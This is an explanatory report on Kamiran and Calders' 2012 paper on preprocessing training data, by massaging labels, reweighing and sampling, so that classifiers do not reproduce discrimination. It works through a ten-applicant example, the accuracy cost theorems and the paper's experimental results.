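# Kamiran and Calders' 2012 methods for removing discrimination from training data

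## The problem: learning from discriminatory data

*Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* is a paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, computer scientists then at Eindhoven University of Technology in the Netherlands. It appeared online in December 2011 and in the 2012 volume of the journal *Knowledge and Information Systems*. It considers an organisation that has records of past decisions biased against some group and wants to train a machine learning program on them without repeating the bias. Kamiran and Calders propose preprocessing, which means changing the training data before learning starts and leaving the learning algorithm as it is.

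The paper extends three papers from 2009. *Classifying without discriminating*, by Kamiran and Calders, introduced massaging, which changes some of the labels in the data. *Building classifiers with independency constraints*, written with their colleague Mykola Pechenizkiy, introduced reweighing, which makes some records count for more than others. *Discrimination-aware classification* helped set out the problem.

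A classifier is a program that assigns new cases to a class. It learns from a table in which each row is a person, each column is an attribute such as education or job type, and one more column holds the label, such as hired or not hired. The learning algorithm looks for patterns in the attributes that predict the label. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2013) point out in *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models* that most such algorithms have accuracy as their only objective. To measure accuracy, researchers usually hold back some of the labelled rows from training and count how many of their labels the classifier predicts correctly. But the held-back rows carry the same bias as the rest. If recruiters used to turn down qualified women, learning to turn down women raises the classifier's accuracy score, and nothing in the objective distinguishes that pattern from one based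 on skill.

### Where the bias comes from

Kamiran and Calders describe three situations in which this happens. In one, an employment bureau wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs, and it labels a past match successful if the company hired the candidate. For senior board positions, companies systematically favored white men. The labels therefore reflect both employers' legitimate preferences and their prejudice, and the bureau wants to learn only the legitimate preferences.

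Data can also be biased without any prejudice. In one example, several researchers survey patients in different hospitals, with ambiguous questions such as whether the patient is anxious. The researcher who covers the Eindhoven area answers yes more readily than the others, so a classifier trained on the pooled surveys will predict anxiety more often for people in Eindhoven. Removing the dependence on region makes sense if one believes that the difference between regions comes from the researchers rather than the patients.

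The last case is a bank that sells mortgages. The bank's risk depends heavily on whether a client's family would help with repayments after a job loss, but the bank cannot easily observe this. If family support correlates with ethnicity, a classifier that uses ethnicity as a stand-in will predict defaults better and earn the bank more money. Kamiran and Calders hold that this is still ethically and legally unacceptable. Unlike in the other two cases, the labels here may all be correct, since they record which clients actually defaulted.

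### The discrimination score

To say how much bias a classifier shows, Kamiran and Calders need a number. They restrict themselves to two classes, positive (the desirable outcome) and negative, and to one sensitive attribute S with two values. The group with the lower rate of positive outcomes is the deprived community, written b, and the group with the higher rate is the favored community, written w. The discrimination score of a classifier C is

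disc(C) = P(C(X) = + | S = w) − P(C(X) = + | S = b)

where C(X) is the class that the classifier gives to person X. In words, it is the favored community's rate of positive predictions minus the deprived community's. The same subtraction, with the recorded labels in place of the predictions, gives the score of a dataset. Later researchers call a score of zero in a classifier's predictions demographic parity.

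The paper's running example is a table of ten job applicants, with columns for sex, ethnicity, highest degree, type of job applied for, and outcome. The numbering is added here for reference.

| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | native | high school | board | + |
| 2 | man | native | university | board | + |
| 3 | man | native | high school | board | + |
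| 4 | man | non-native | high school | healthcare | + |
| 5 | man | non-native | university | healthcare | − |
| 6 | woman | non-native | university | education | − |
| 7 | woman | native | high school | education | − |
| 8 | woman | native | none | healthcare | + |
| 9 | woman | non-native | university | education | − |
| 10 | woman | native | high school | board | + |

Four of the five men and two of the five women got a positive outcome, so the score is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

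Kamiran and Calders measure discrimination as the difference between the two groups' rates of positive outcomes. They start from the ordinary statistical test for whether two proportions differ, which divides the difference by a measure of sampling error. That test addresses only whether a gap exists, so they use the difference itself to measure its size. They concede that similar arguments would support an information-based measure or a ratio (here the women's rate is half the men's), and they choose the difference partly because it is easy to understand. They also assume plenty of data. Ten applicants would prove nothing, because if the six positive outcomes were assigned at random, at least four would go to men about one time in four.

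### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

Deleting the column for sex before training can still produce a classifier that discriminates, even more than the data does. In the table of applicants, a simple rule that fits well without that column would be to accept everyone who applied for a board or healthcare job and reject everyone who applied for a job in education. This rule is right about every applicant except number 5. It accepts all five men and two of the five women, which gives it a discrimination score of 60 points, compared with 40 in the data.

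Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the banks that once drew a red line on a map around districts where they would not invest. They measured it by training decision trees on four real datasets, both with and without the sensitive attribute. A decision tree classifies each case through a series of questions about its attributes.

| Dataset | Sensitive attribute | Score with it (points) | Score without it (points) |
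|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | age | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census Income | sex | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and Crimes | Black share of residents, high or low | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch 2001 census | sex | 34.91 | 17.92 |

The German credit dataset lists loan applicants and their credit ratings. Deleting the applicants' ages does not hide them, because attributes such as home ownership predict age. Census Income covers 48,842 people in the United States, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. In Communities and Crimes, the task is to classify 1,994 American communities by their level of violent crime, so the discrimination score compares communities rather than individuals. The Dutch dataset has 60,420 records after cleaning, and the task is to predict who holds a prestigious occupation.

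The effect of deleting the sex column varied by dataset. On Census Income, the discrimination score rose by a fraction of a point. On the Dutch census, deletion removed about half of the discrimination, but the remaining gap of almost 18 points is still large. The other columns probably explain the difference. Census Income includes a person's family relationship, with values such as husband and wife, which nearly reveal the person's sex. In the Dutch data, many attributes correlate only weakly with sex, as Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders observed in *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (2011).

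The practice is now called "fairness through unawareness", and opinion on it is divided. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, describes it as still the dominant paradigm and sets out its limits. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness from the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, argue that it can reduce discrimination without necessarily lowering accuracy. The Dutch figures are consistent with the claim that it can reduce discrimination, but the Census figures show that it does not do so reliably.

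Deleting the correlated attributes too can discard useful information. A postal code that reveals race may also carry information about house prices, which a lender has good reason to want. Deletion is not a safe legal defence either. Kamiran and Calders cite the Australian Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers less favorable treatment because of "a characteristic that appertains generally to persons of the sex".

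### The task and its three assumptions

The task is to learn a classifier with high accuracy and a low discrimination score on future cases. Reducing discrimination generally reduces accuracy, so Kamiran and Calders must define a good compromise between the two. They make three assumptions, which they call strong.

Assumption A1 is that the goal is to find the most accurate classifier among those with a discrimination score of zero, where accuracy means agreement with the labels as given. This looks odd if the labels come from prejudiced decisions, and Kamiran and Calders admit that it is debatable. They argue that any alternative requires guessing which labels are wrong, and that the evaluation would then favor whichever algorithm made the same guess. They see no difficulty in the mortgage case, where the labels are correct.

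Assumption A2 lets the learning algorithm use the sensitive attribute in training but bars the classifier from using it in prediction. A classifier with access to each applicant's sex could cancel a bias against women by adding a bonus for being a woman. Kamiran and Calders call this reverse discrimination, and a company that is legally accountable for its decisions may not want to defend it. They also find it contradictory to use sex to make decisions that should be independent of it. A2 restricts only the classifier's input, so a classifier trained on altered data may still raise women's chances by favoring other attributes that women tend to have.

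Assumption A3 is that the overall share of positive predictions stays close to the share of positive labels in the data. This fits cases where positive outcomes are limited, such as a bank's loans or a university's places. More positive predictions for one group therefore mean fewer for the other. If four of five men and two of five women get jobs, bringing the discrimination score to zero with the same six jobs means hiring three of each, which is one more woman and one fewer man.

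### Differences that have an explanation

The discrimination score counts every difference between the groups as discrimination, and Kamiran and Calders give an example where that seems wrong. If many more men than women have had two or more car accidents, an insurer that rejects people because of their accident record will reject more men. They consider this perfectly acceptable, since the record explains the difference. Yet the score, with men as the deprived community, is above zero. To bring it to zero, the insurer would have to accept some men with worse records than women it rejected.

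Car insurance is also one of their legal examples. In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the Test-Achats case that, from 21 December 2012, insurers could no longer charge individual men and women different premiums on the basis of sex. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), issued a few weeks after the paper went online, insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex, provided these are "true risk factors in their own right". Motor insurers should still be allowed to use engine size, even if men statistically drive more powerful cars, but not the driver's height or weight. The law in this example therefore bans the use of sex and mere substitutes for it but tolerates a remaining gap between men's and women's average premiums, which makes it less strict than requiring a score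 of zero.

Žliobaitė and colleagues worked out an answer the same year. They split the total gap into a part that a legitimate attribute explains and a remainder, which they call bad discrimination, and remove only the remainder. In their example, 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to an invented university with two programmes.

| Programme | Women accepted | Men accepted | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
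| Medicine | 120 of 800 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20% |
| Computer science | 70 of 200 (35%) | 360 of 800 (45%) | 40% |
| Both | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | |

The total gap is 22 points. Part of it arises because most women apply to medicine, where the odds are worse for everyone, and part because each programme favors men. To separate the two, one needs the rate at which each programme would have admitted people had it treated the sexes alike. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the average of the men's and women's rates, which gives the last column. At those rates 36% of the men and 24% of the women would get in. So 12 points of the gap are explainable and the other 10 are bad discrimination. In general, for an explanatory attribute with values e₁, e₂ and so on,

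D(explainable) = Σ [P(eᵢ | men) − P(eᵢ | women)] × P*(+ | eᵢ)

where P* is the corrected rate, and the bad part is whatever remains of the total.

The choice of corrected rate affects how much of the gap counts as discrimination. Using each programme's actual overall rate, 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science, would increase the explainable part to 15.6 points and reduce the bad part to 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this option because medicine's overall rate is low partly because of bias against women, who make up most of its applicants. Using that rate would shift the discrimination from sex to programme. Their average is based on a model in which past decision-makers added a fixed bonus to men's scores and subtracted the same amount from women's, so the bias changes the outcome only for people near the threshold.

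They then adapted two of the preprocessing methods, massaging and preferential sampling, to work separately within each programme, or more generally within each value of the explanatory attribute. On the Census Income data, the original versions overcorrected, leaving a bias in the opposite direction when marital status was the explanation. The local versions brought bad discrimination close to zero for nearly every explanatory attribute and lowered accuracy by at most 5%. The local versions did less well on the Dutch data, where few attributes correlate strongly with sex.

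It is hard to decide which attributes may count as explanations. In the Census data women work 36.4 hours a week on average and men 42.4, and most people would accept hours as a reason for some difference in income. Family relationship explains far more of the gap, but only because "husband" and "wife" are nearly equivalent to sex. Statistics alone can't determine which of the two is legitimate. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field, and Kamiran and Žliobaitė do the same in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013). The method also assumes that past decision-makers discriminated directly by sex and not through the explanatory attribute. If the university had made medicine harder to enter because women applied there, the formula would count the resulting difference in admissions as explainable.

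The journal paper mentions such conditional constraints only as future work. The methods in it take the whole gap as the thing to remove.

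## Four ways to change the training data

Kamiran and Calders use suppression, which deletes the sensitive attribute and the attributes most correlated with it, as a baseline. They propose massaging, reweighing, and two forms of sampling, uniform and preferential. Each of these proposed methods changes the training data until the data's discrimination score is zero, or as close to zero as rounding allows, while keeping the overall share of positive labels the same. An ordinary learning algorithm then trains on the result.

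The table below shows what three of the methods do to the ten job applicants, with sex as the sensitive attribute. It omits uniform sampling because the result differs with every random draw. The score is an estimated probability of a positive outcome, which Kamiran and Calders computed with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each attribute as a separate piece of evidence. The last column is this report's own calculation from their rules, since they give no such example for preferential sampling.

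| No. | Sex | Outcome | Score | Label after massaging | Weight in reweighing | Copies after preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | + | 98% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | man | + | 89% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | man | + | 98% | + | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | man | + | 69% | **−** | 0.75 | **0** |
| 5 | man | − | 30% | − | 2 | **2** |
| 6 | woman | − | 2% | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 7 | woman | − | 40% | **+** | 0.67 | **0** |
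| 8 | woman | + | 76% | + | 1.5 | **2** |
| 9 | woman | − | 2% | − | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | woman | + | 93% | + | 1.5 | 1 |

### Massaging

Massaging changes some rejected women's labels to positive and the same number of accepted men's labels to negative. Let D be the dataset, D_b and D_w the deprived and favored communities within it, and p_b and p_w their numbers of positive labels. Vertical bars denote the size of a group. After M such swaps the discrimination score is

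(p_w − M)/|D_w| − (p_b + M)/|D_b| = disc(D) − M × (1/|D_w| + 1/|D_b|)

The two communities together make up the whole dataset, so the bracket equals |D| / (|D_b| × |D_w|). Setting the score to zero gives

M = disc(D) × |D_b| × |D_w| / |D|

For the ten applicants this is 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1, so one swap is enough. When M is not a whole number, Kamiran and Calders round it up, which leaves a slight bias in the other direction. They also prove that fewer label changes cannot remove the discrimination if the total number of positive labels stays fixed. For the whole Census Income dataset, with 16,192 women, 32,650 men and a score of 19.45 points, the formula gives about 2,100 swaps, which would change almost 9% of all labels.

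The method chooses whose labels to change with a ranker, a model that estimates each person's probability of belonging to the positive class. It sorts the rejected women from the highest score down and the accepted men from the lowest score up, then changes the labels of the first M people on each list. Here the rejected women have scores of 40%, 2% and 2%, and the accepted men have 69%, 89%, 98% and 98%. Number 7 therefore becomes positive and number 4 becomes negative. Three of the five men and three of the five women then have a positive label. Changing the labels of borderline people should reduce accuracy the least, because their other attributes are the weakest evidence of their class.

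The ranker learns from the original, biased data. Kamiran and colleagues accept that it may discriminate and would be unacceptable as a final product, but massaging uses it only to compare women with women and men with men. Recalculating the example's scores with the standard Naive Bayes formula, including its usual correction for small counts, reproduces the published values to within a point. If the sex column is left out, numbers 4 and 7, the two people massaging picks out, both score 54%, so the whole gap between the man's 69% and the woman's 40% comes from sex.

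Massaging conflicts somewhat with assumption A1. Kamiran and Calders defend A1 by saying that they do not want to guess which labels are wrong, and massaging looks very much like such a guess. However, it changes only the training data, and they still measure accuracy against the original labels.

The abstract of *Classifying without discriminating* describes massaging as making "the least intrusive modifications" that lead to an unbiased dataset. In 2012, Kamiran and Calders called it "rather intrusive" because it replaces recorded outcomes with invented ones. Both descriptions are fair, since the first is about how many changes massaging makes and the second is about what kind.

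Massaging also stops as soon as the two rates match, even if similar people still have different labels. A 2011 method by Luong, Ruggieri and Turini instead finds people who were treated significantly differently from the most similar people in the other group, and changes labels until no such cases remain. Kamiran and Calders think the resulting dataset is probably preferable from a legal point of view, but they are unsure whether a classifier trained on it would be free of discrimination.

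### Reweighing

Reweighing leaves every label alone and gives each person a weight instead. If sex and outcome were statistically independent, the share of people who are both women and accepted would be the share of women times the share of accepted people, or 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The actual share is 20%. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual one, which for group s and class c is

W(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c)

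Since P(s, c) = P(s) × P(c | s), the formula simplifies to

W(s, c) = P(c) / P(c | s)

This is the overall rate of the outcome divided by the group's own rate. The four weights in the example are:

- accepted women: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- rejected women: 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67
- accepted men: 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75
- rejected men: 0.4 / 0.2 = 2

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a weight above 1 means the combination is rarer in the data than independence would predict. Early in their 2013 chapter, Kamiran and colleagues mistakenly say that unsuccessful women get the higher weights, but they calculate a weight of 0.67 for this group.

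The two accepted women now count as 2 × 1.5 = 3 people and the three rejected women as 3 × 0.67 ≈ 2. The four accepted men count as 4 × 0.75 = 3 and the one rejected man as 2. The weighted acceptance rate is 3/5, or 60%, for both sexes, the same as the overall rate in the original data. This works for any dataset because the weights in each group add up to the group's size, and the weights of its members with positive labels add up to that size times the overall positive rate.

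*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), a benchmark of four preprocessing methods, confirms this on real data. Reweighing the Census Income data raised the ratio between the two groups' positive rates from 0.360 to exactly 1 and kept the overall base rate at 0.239. Reweighing also brought the ratio to 1 on the benchmark's two other datasets, and none of the other three methods reached 1 on all three. These figures describe the training data, not any classifier's predictions.

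#### How a learner uses the weights

Some learning algorithms, such as decision trees, work by counting. A decision tree counts the positive and negative cases that each possible question would separate. If the cases have weights, it adds up the weights instead. Three of the ten applicants applied for healthcare jobs. Numbers 4 and 8 were accepted, and number 5 was rejected. Acceptance leads by 2 to 1 without weights, but only by 2.25 to 2 with them.

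Other algorithms adjust a model step by step to reduce a total penalty for errors, known as the loss, and the weight multiplies each person's penalty. In either case, a whole-number weight should have the same effect as repeating the record, according to the *Glossary of Common Terms and API Elements* for scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library. Giving number 5 a weight of 2 is like listing him twice. According to the glossary, some of the library's learners do not implement this equivalence correctly as of version 1.8, and several are sensitive to the overall scale of the weights. Reweighing should cause little trouble with scale, because its weights always average 1.

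The weights can change which rule a learner chooses. Suppose a learner uses one attribute other than sex and chooses the rule whose errors have the smallest total weight. On the original table, where every error counts equally, it would choose the job-type rule from the previous section, which favors men but is wrong only about number 5. After reweighing, that error has a weight of 2. Accepting only natives is wrong about numbers 4 and 7, with a total weight of 0.75 + 0.67 = 1.42. Rejecting only people with a university degree is wrong about numbers 2 and 7, with the same total weight. The learner would choose one of these two rules, and either one accepts three men and three women.

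#### Reweighing as cost-sensitive learning

Kamiran and Calders describe reweighing as an instance of cost-sensitive learning, in which some errors count for more than others. Their example is a spam filter, where blocking a legitimate message is much worse than letting spam through. In the reweighed table, rejecting a woman labelled accepted counts twice as much as rejecting a man labelled accepted (1.5 against 0.75). Accepting a man labelled rejected counts three times as much as accepting a woman labelled rejected. Both differences push the classifier towards accepting more people who resemble the women in the data and fewer who resemble the men.

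In the spam example, the costs reflect the harm each error does, but reweighing sets its costs from the group counts alone, regardless of how much harm a wrong rejection does.

### Uniform sampling

Some learning algorithms cannot take weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders turn the weights into group sizes and build a new dataset in which every record counts once. Multiplying each group's size by its weight gives three accepted and two rejected people of each sex:

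| Group | Original size | Weight | New size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Uniform sampling fills each group by drawing at random from its original members, with replacement, so the same person can be drawn more than once. Number 5, the only rejected man, always appears twice. The group of accepted women grows from two to three, drawn from numbers 8 and 10. A quarter of the time, all three draws produce the same woman and the other drops out. On average, each person appears as often as his or her weight indicates.

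A single draw can distort other patterns in a small dataset. Number 2 is the only successful applicant with a university degree, and the chance that he is missing from the new data is (3/4)³, or 42%. The only university graduates in the learner's training data would then be rejected applicants. With tens of thousands of records, these distortions matter much less, although two runs will still produce somewhat different classifiers.

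The 2013 chapter describes a looser version called resampling, which draws from the whole dataset at once and uses each weight as a relative chance of selection, so the group sizes vary too. In ten draws from the applicants, number 5, the only rejected man, would have a 20% chance of selection each time and would be missing from about 11% of samples. Papers use these names inconsistently. *The more the merrier* (2025), a paper on credit scoring, describes reweighing as resampling with replacement, so a study that reports results for "reweighing" may have used random draws rather than weights.

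### Preferential sampling

Preferential sampling aims for the same group sizes but uses a ranker to choose whom to duplicate and whom to drop. Kamiran and Calders reason that past discrimination is most likely to have affected people near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, because strong candidates would have been hired and very weak ones rejected regardless.

The method starts from the original dataset and shrinks a group by removing the members closest to the boundary. To enlarge a group, it duplicates the member closest to the boundary, moves both copies to the end of the ranking, and repeats until the group is large enough. Moving the copies back keeps the method from duplicating the same borderline person every time.

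Among the ten applicants this requires four changes:

- Accepted women must go from two to three, so number 8 (76%) gets a second copy, as she is closer to the boundary than number 10 (93%).
- Rejected men must go from one to two, so number 5 (30%) gets a second copy.
- Rejected women must go from three to two, so number 7 (40%) drops out.
- Accepted men must go from four to three, so number 4 (69%) drops out.

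Preferential sampling deletes the records of people 4 and 7, the same two people whose labels massaging changes. It replaces them with copies of the records of a woman who was accepted and a man who was rejected, so no record in the new dataset has a false label.

Algorithm 5 in the paper contains a misprint. Line 13, which adds the remaining copies of rejected members of the favored community, has W(b, −) where it should have W(w, −). Following the line as printed would mean making four copies of number 5 instead of two.

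The choice of ranker is open. In their experiments, Kamiran and Calders used Naive Bayes for preferential sampling, and for massaging they tried both Naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbor method, which scores a person by the labels of the most similar people. Wiśniewski and Biecek's (2021) *fairmodels*, a package for the programming language R, includes both forms of sampling but does not train a ranker, so users have to choose a model and supply its scores.

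### How the methods compare

| Method | What it alters | Needs a ranker | Learner must accept weights | Involves chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | labels of borderline people | yes | no | no |
| Reweighing | how much each person counts | no | yes | no |
| Uniform sampling | number of copies, at random | no | no | yes |
| Preferential sampling | number of copies of borderline people | yes | no | no |

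Preprocessing is attractive because it works with many kinds of classifier. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems*, count all preprocessing methods as independent of the model by definition. But *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that reweighing requires a model that can take the weights into account. Waller and colleagues also list intrusiveness as a drawback of preprocessing in general and cite Kamiran and Calders for it. Kamiran and Calders, however, make this criticism of massaging, and offer reweighing as a way to avoid the problem.

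All four methods balance the data for only one sensitive attribute. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by gender may introduce discrimination by age. In the applicant table, correcting for sex can widen the gap by ethnicity. Originally, five of the six natives and one of the four non-natives have a positive outcome, a gap of 58 percentage points. After massaging or preferential sampling for sex, all of the natives and none of the non-natives have a positive label, a gap of 100 points. Reweighing widens the gap from 58 to 70 points. A table of ten people exaggerates the effect, but nothing in the procedures prevents it in a larger one.

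### From balanced data to balanced predictions

The methods all rely on the assumption that a classifier trained on data without discrimination will discriminate less in its own predictions. Kamiran and Calders call this likely but do not claim to prove it. The 2013 chapter lists the lack of any guarantee about the final classifier as a disadvantage of preprocessing.

The premise can fail in at least two ways. First, the learner may be insensitive to the change. Ties aside, a nearest-neighbor classifier that copies the label of the single most similar person will make the same predictions whatever the weights are. Second, a classifier usually converts a probability into a yes or no at a cut-off of 50%, so groups with the same average probability can have different acceptance rates. Suppose every woman scores 60%, while three in five men score 100% and the rest score 0%. The average is 60%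 for both sexes, but the classifier accepts all of the women and only 60% of the men.

Methods that correct a finished classifier can keep adjusting it until its measured discrimination reaches zero, but each type of classifier needs its own method. Kamiran and Calders chose the more general approach of altering only the training data, and tested its premise by experiment. They measured accuracy and discrimination on separate, unaltered records.

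## What lower discrimination costs in accuracy

Before testing their methods, Kamiran and Calders work out how much accuracy a classifier must, in principle, give up for each point its discrimination falls. Their standard is the DA-optimal classifier, where DA stands for discrimination and accuracy. A classifier is DA-optimal within a set if no other classifier in the set is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Lower discrimination always counts as better, even below zero, so a classifier that favors women over men can also be DA-optimal, but it loses still more accuracy.

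### The price for a perfect classifier

A classifier that predicts every recorded label correctly has 100% accuracy and the same discrimination score as the data. The only ways to lower that score are to accept women whose recorded label is negative or reject men whose recorded label is positive, and each such change is an error.

Let d_b be the number of women, d_w the number of men and d the total. Accepting one more woman lowers the score by 1/d_b, and rejecting one more man lowers it by 1/d_w. Either change costs 1/d in accuracy. It is therefore cheapest to make all the changes in the smaller group, where each person makes up a larger share. This gives the first half of Theorem 1:

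accuracy lost = min(d_b, d_w)/d × discrimination removed

If the overall share of positive predictions must stay fixed, every extra woman accepted requires one more man rejected. Such a pair costs 2/d in accuracy and, like a swap in massaging, lowers the score by d/(d_b × d_w). Dividing one by the other gives the second half:

accuracy lost = 2 × (d_b/d) × (d_w/d) × discrimination removed

Both relationships are linear, so each point of discrimination removed lowers accuracy by the same amount. The loss is largest when the groups are the same size, at half a point of accuracy for each point of discrimination. Among the ten job applicants, removing 40 points of discrimination lowers accuracy by 20 points, or two wrong predictions out of ten. If the smaller group makes up 5% of the data, the loss is less than a tenth of a point for each point removed.

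Women make up about a third of the people in Census Income. The formulas therefore give these costs for removing its full 19.45 points of discrimination:

| | Changing predictions for women only | Keeping the share of positives fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost per point of discrimination | 0.33 points | 0.44 points |
| Predictions changed | about 3,150 | about 2,106 pairs |
| Total accuracy lost | 6.4 points | 8.6 points |

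The second total equals the share of labels that massaging would change, because massaging makes the same pairs of changes to labels instead of predictions.

### Imperfect classifiers and borderline cases

Real classifiers make mistakes, and changing a wrong prediction corrects it. If a classifier is correct for 86% of people, changing 100 of its predictions at random makes about 86 right ones wrong and 14 wrong ones right, a net loss of 72 correct predictions. In general, the expected loss per change is 2acc − 1, where acc is the classifier's accuracy as a fraction. Theorem 2 multiplies both accuracy losses from Theorem 1 by this factor.

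The theorem assumes that whether a prediction changes is independent of whether it was correct. Because the changes depend on a person's group and predicted class, the classifier would have to be equally reliable for men and women, and for positive and negative predictions, which is unlikely to hold exactly. Only about 24% of the people in Census Income have a positive label, so a classifier's positive predictions are probably wrong more often than its negative ones. Changing more men's predictions to negative would then reduce accuracy by less than the theorem predicts, and changing more women's to positive would reduce it by more.

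Most classifiers compute a score before they predict yes or no, and the score helps in choosing whose predictions to change. If the scores are accurate probabilities, someone at 52% has a 52% chance of a positive label and a 48% chance of a negative one. Rejecting that person loses 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 correct predictions on average, while rejecting someone at 95% loses 0.90. Kamiran and Calders therefore consider classifiers with a separate cut-off for each group. Lowering the women's cut-off and raising the men's changes the borderline cases first, with almost no loss of accuracy. Each further change loses more accuracy as the cut-offs reach people whose class is more certain, so the straight line relating accuracy to discrimination becomes a curve that starts nearly flat and gets steeper.

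Kamiran and Calders plotted this curve for three classifiers on Census Income (a decision tree, a 3-nearest-neighbor classifier and Naive Bayes) rather than deriving it mathematically. The versions that used scores did considerably better than those that changed predictions at random.

These optimal classifiers break assumption A2 because they use each person's sex to make decisions, so a man and a woman with the same score can get different decisions. Kamiran and Calders treat these classifiers as an upper limit to approach, not as something to deploy. A classifier without access to a person's sex has less information, so in theory it cannot do better. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) cites two later theoretical studies that also found separate cut-offs to be optimal.

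### What the 2012 experiments found

Kamiran and Calders tested five variants of preprocessing: reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two different rankers. They combined each variant with Naive Bayes, a decision tree, and three nearest-neighbor classifiers, which take a vote among the 1, 3 or 7 most similar records. They ran these 25 combinations on Census Income, the Dutch 2001 census, and Communities and Crimes. For comparison, they trained classifiers on unaltered data and on data with suppression applied.

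Kamiran and Calders measured the results with 10-fold cross-validation. They split a dataset into ten parts, preprocessed nine of them, trained a classifier on those nine and tested it on the unaltered tenth. They repeated this until each part had been the test set once. They left all learners at their default settings. They ran the experiments once with the sensitive attribute hidden from the finished classifier, as A2 requires, and once with it available, and the results were very similar.

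A 7-nearest-neighbor classifier had a discrimination score of 17.93 points on Census Income with sex hidden and no preprocessing. Preferential sampling cut the score to 0.11, which is effectively zero because the sampling error with this many records is roughly 0.4 points. Deleting the sex column instead lowered the score only slightly.

Kamiran and Calders report that preferential sampling cut the discrimination of a decision tree that could use sex as an attribute from 16.48 to 3.32 points, while its accuracy fell 1.75 points, from 86.05% to 84.3%. For a classifier this accurate, Theorem 2 implies that removing the same amount of discrimination through random changes would lower accuracy by 3.1 points, or by 4.2 if the share of positive predictions stayed fixed. This comparison is this report's own and is only approximate, since retraining a tree can also change its overall share of positive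 predictions. Still, it fits the argument that changing borderline cases reduces accuracy less. The loss is also modest compared with the tree's advantage over rejecting everyone, which would be right about 76% of the time on this dataset. The tree lost less than a fifth of that advantage of about 10 points.

Kamiran and Calders show their full results as scatter plots, with discrimination on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, so the best results are at the top left. Each marker is one combination of learner and preprocessing method. Each line shows the results of suppression, starting at the top right with a classifier trained on the unaltered data and generally moving left and down as they delete the sensitive attribute and more of the attributes correlated with it. A marker above and to the left of a line has higher accuracy and lower discrimination than the nearby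 classifiers on that line.

Almost all the preprocessing combinations beat these lines on Census Income. Massaging and preferential sampling are in the top left of the plot. Reweighing and uniform sampling do less well, though Kamiran and Calders call their results reasonable. Massaging and preferential sampling probably do better because they concentrate their changes near the boundary between acceptance and rejection, where a small change in the data can alter a prediction. Reweighing treats everyone with the same sex and label alike, though it still kept accuracy high. On the other two datasets, preprocessing lowered discrimination considerably from around 40 points, and Kamiran and Calders describe the loss of accuracy as very small.

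Kamiran and Calders also found that massaging removes more discrimination when the learner is unstable, meaning that small changes in the training data strongly affect its predictions. They tested this by varying the number of neighbors that vote in a nearest-neighbor classifier from 1 to 19. A single changed label can reverse a prediction when only one neighbor votes, but the other neighbors can outvote it when there are 19. Both discrimination and accuracy rose with the number of neighbors, over a range of about four points for discrimination and two for accuracy. They therefore recommend an unstable learner if low discrimination matters most and a stable one if accuracy does. The pattern did not hold in the preferential sampling results above, where the decision tree, which they count as unstable, kept more discrimination than the 7-nearest-neighbor classifier.

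Kamiran and Calders also compared preprocessing with two approaches that change the learning algorithm. One builds decision trees under a constraint against discrimination, and the other uses three modified versions of Naive Bayes. Among Census Income results with discrimination scores between 0 and 4 points, preprocessing was clearly more accurate than the best Naive Bayes result and about as accurate as the trees.

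### Whether the lost accuracy is real

All of these figures measure agreement with the recorded labels. If the labels are themselves discriminatory, a classifier's measured accuracy may fall because it makes better decisions. Suppose that prejudice led to the rejection of applicant 7, a woman who deserved the job, and the acceptance of applicant 4, a man who did not. A classifier that corrects both decisions has a discrimination score of zero. It agrees with only eight of the ten recorded labels but with all ten deserved outcomes, while a classifier that reproduces the records agrees with all ten labels but only eight deserved outcomes. Measured against the deserved outcomes, the 20-point accuracy loss in Theorem 1 is therefore a 20-point gain.

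The example also illustrates how Kamiran and Calders defend assumption A1, by arguing that a test based on guessed labels favors methods that make the same guess. Massaging changes the labels of exactly persons 4 and 7, so it would look perfect only because the test uses the same guessed labels.

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, simulated biased labels so that they would know the correct ones. They generated data in which the correct label was independent of the group, then corrupted some labels to one group's disadvantage. They trained several classifiers on the corrupted labels, including one that used reweighing, and tested them on both the corrupted and the correct labels. The fairer classifiers sometimes did worse than an ordinary one on the corrupted labels, but they did better on the correct labels, and their lead there grew as the bias increased.

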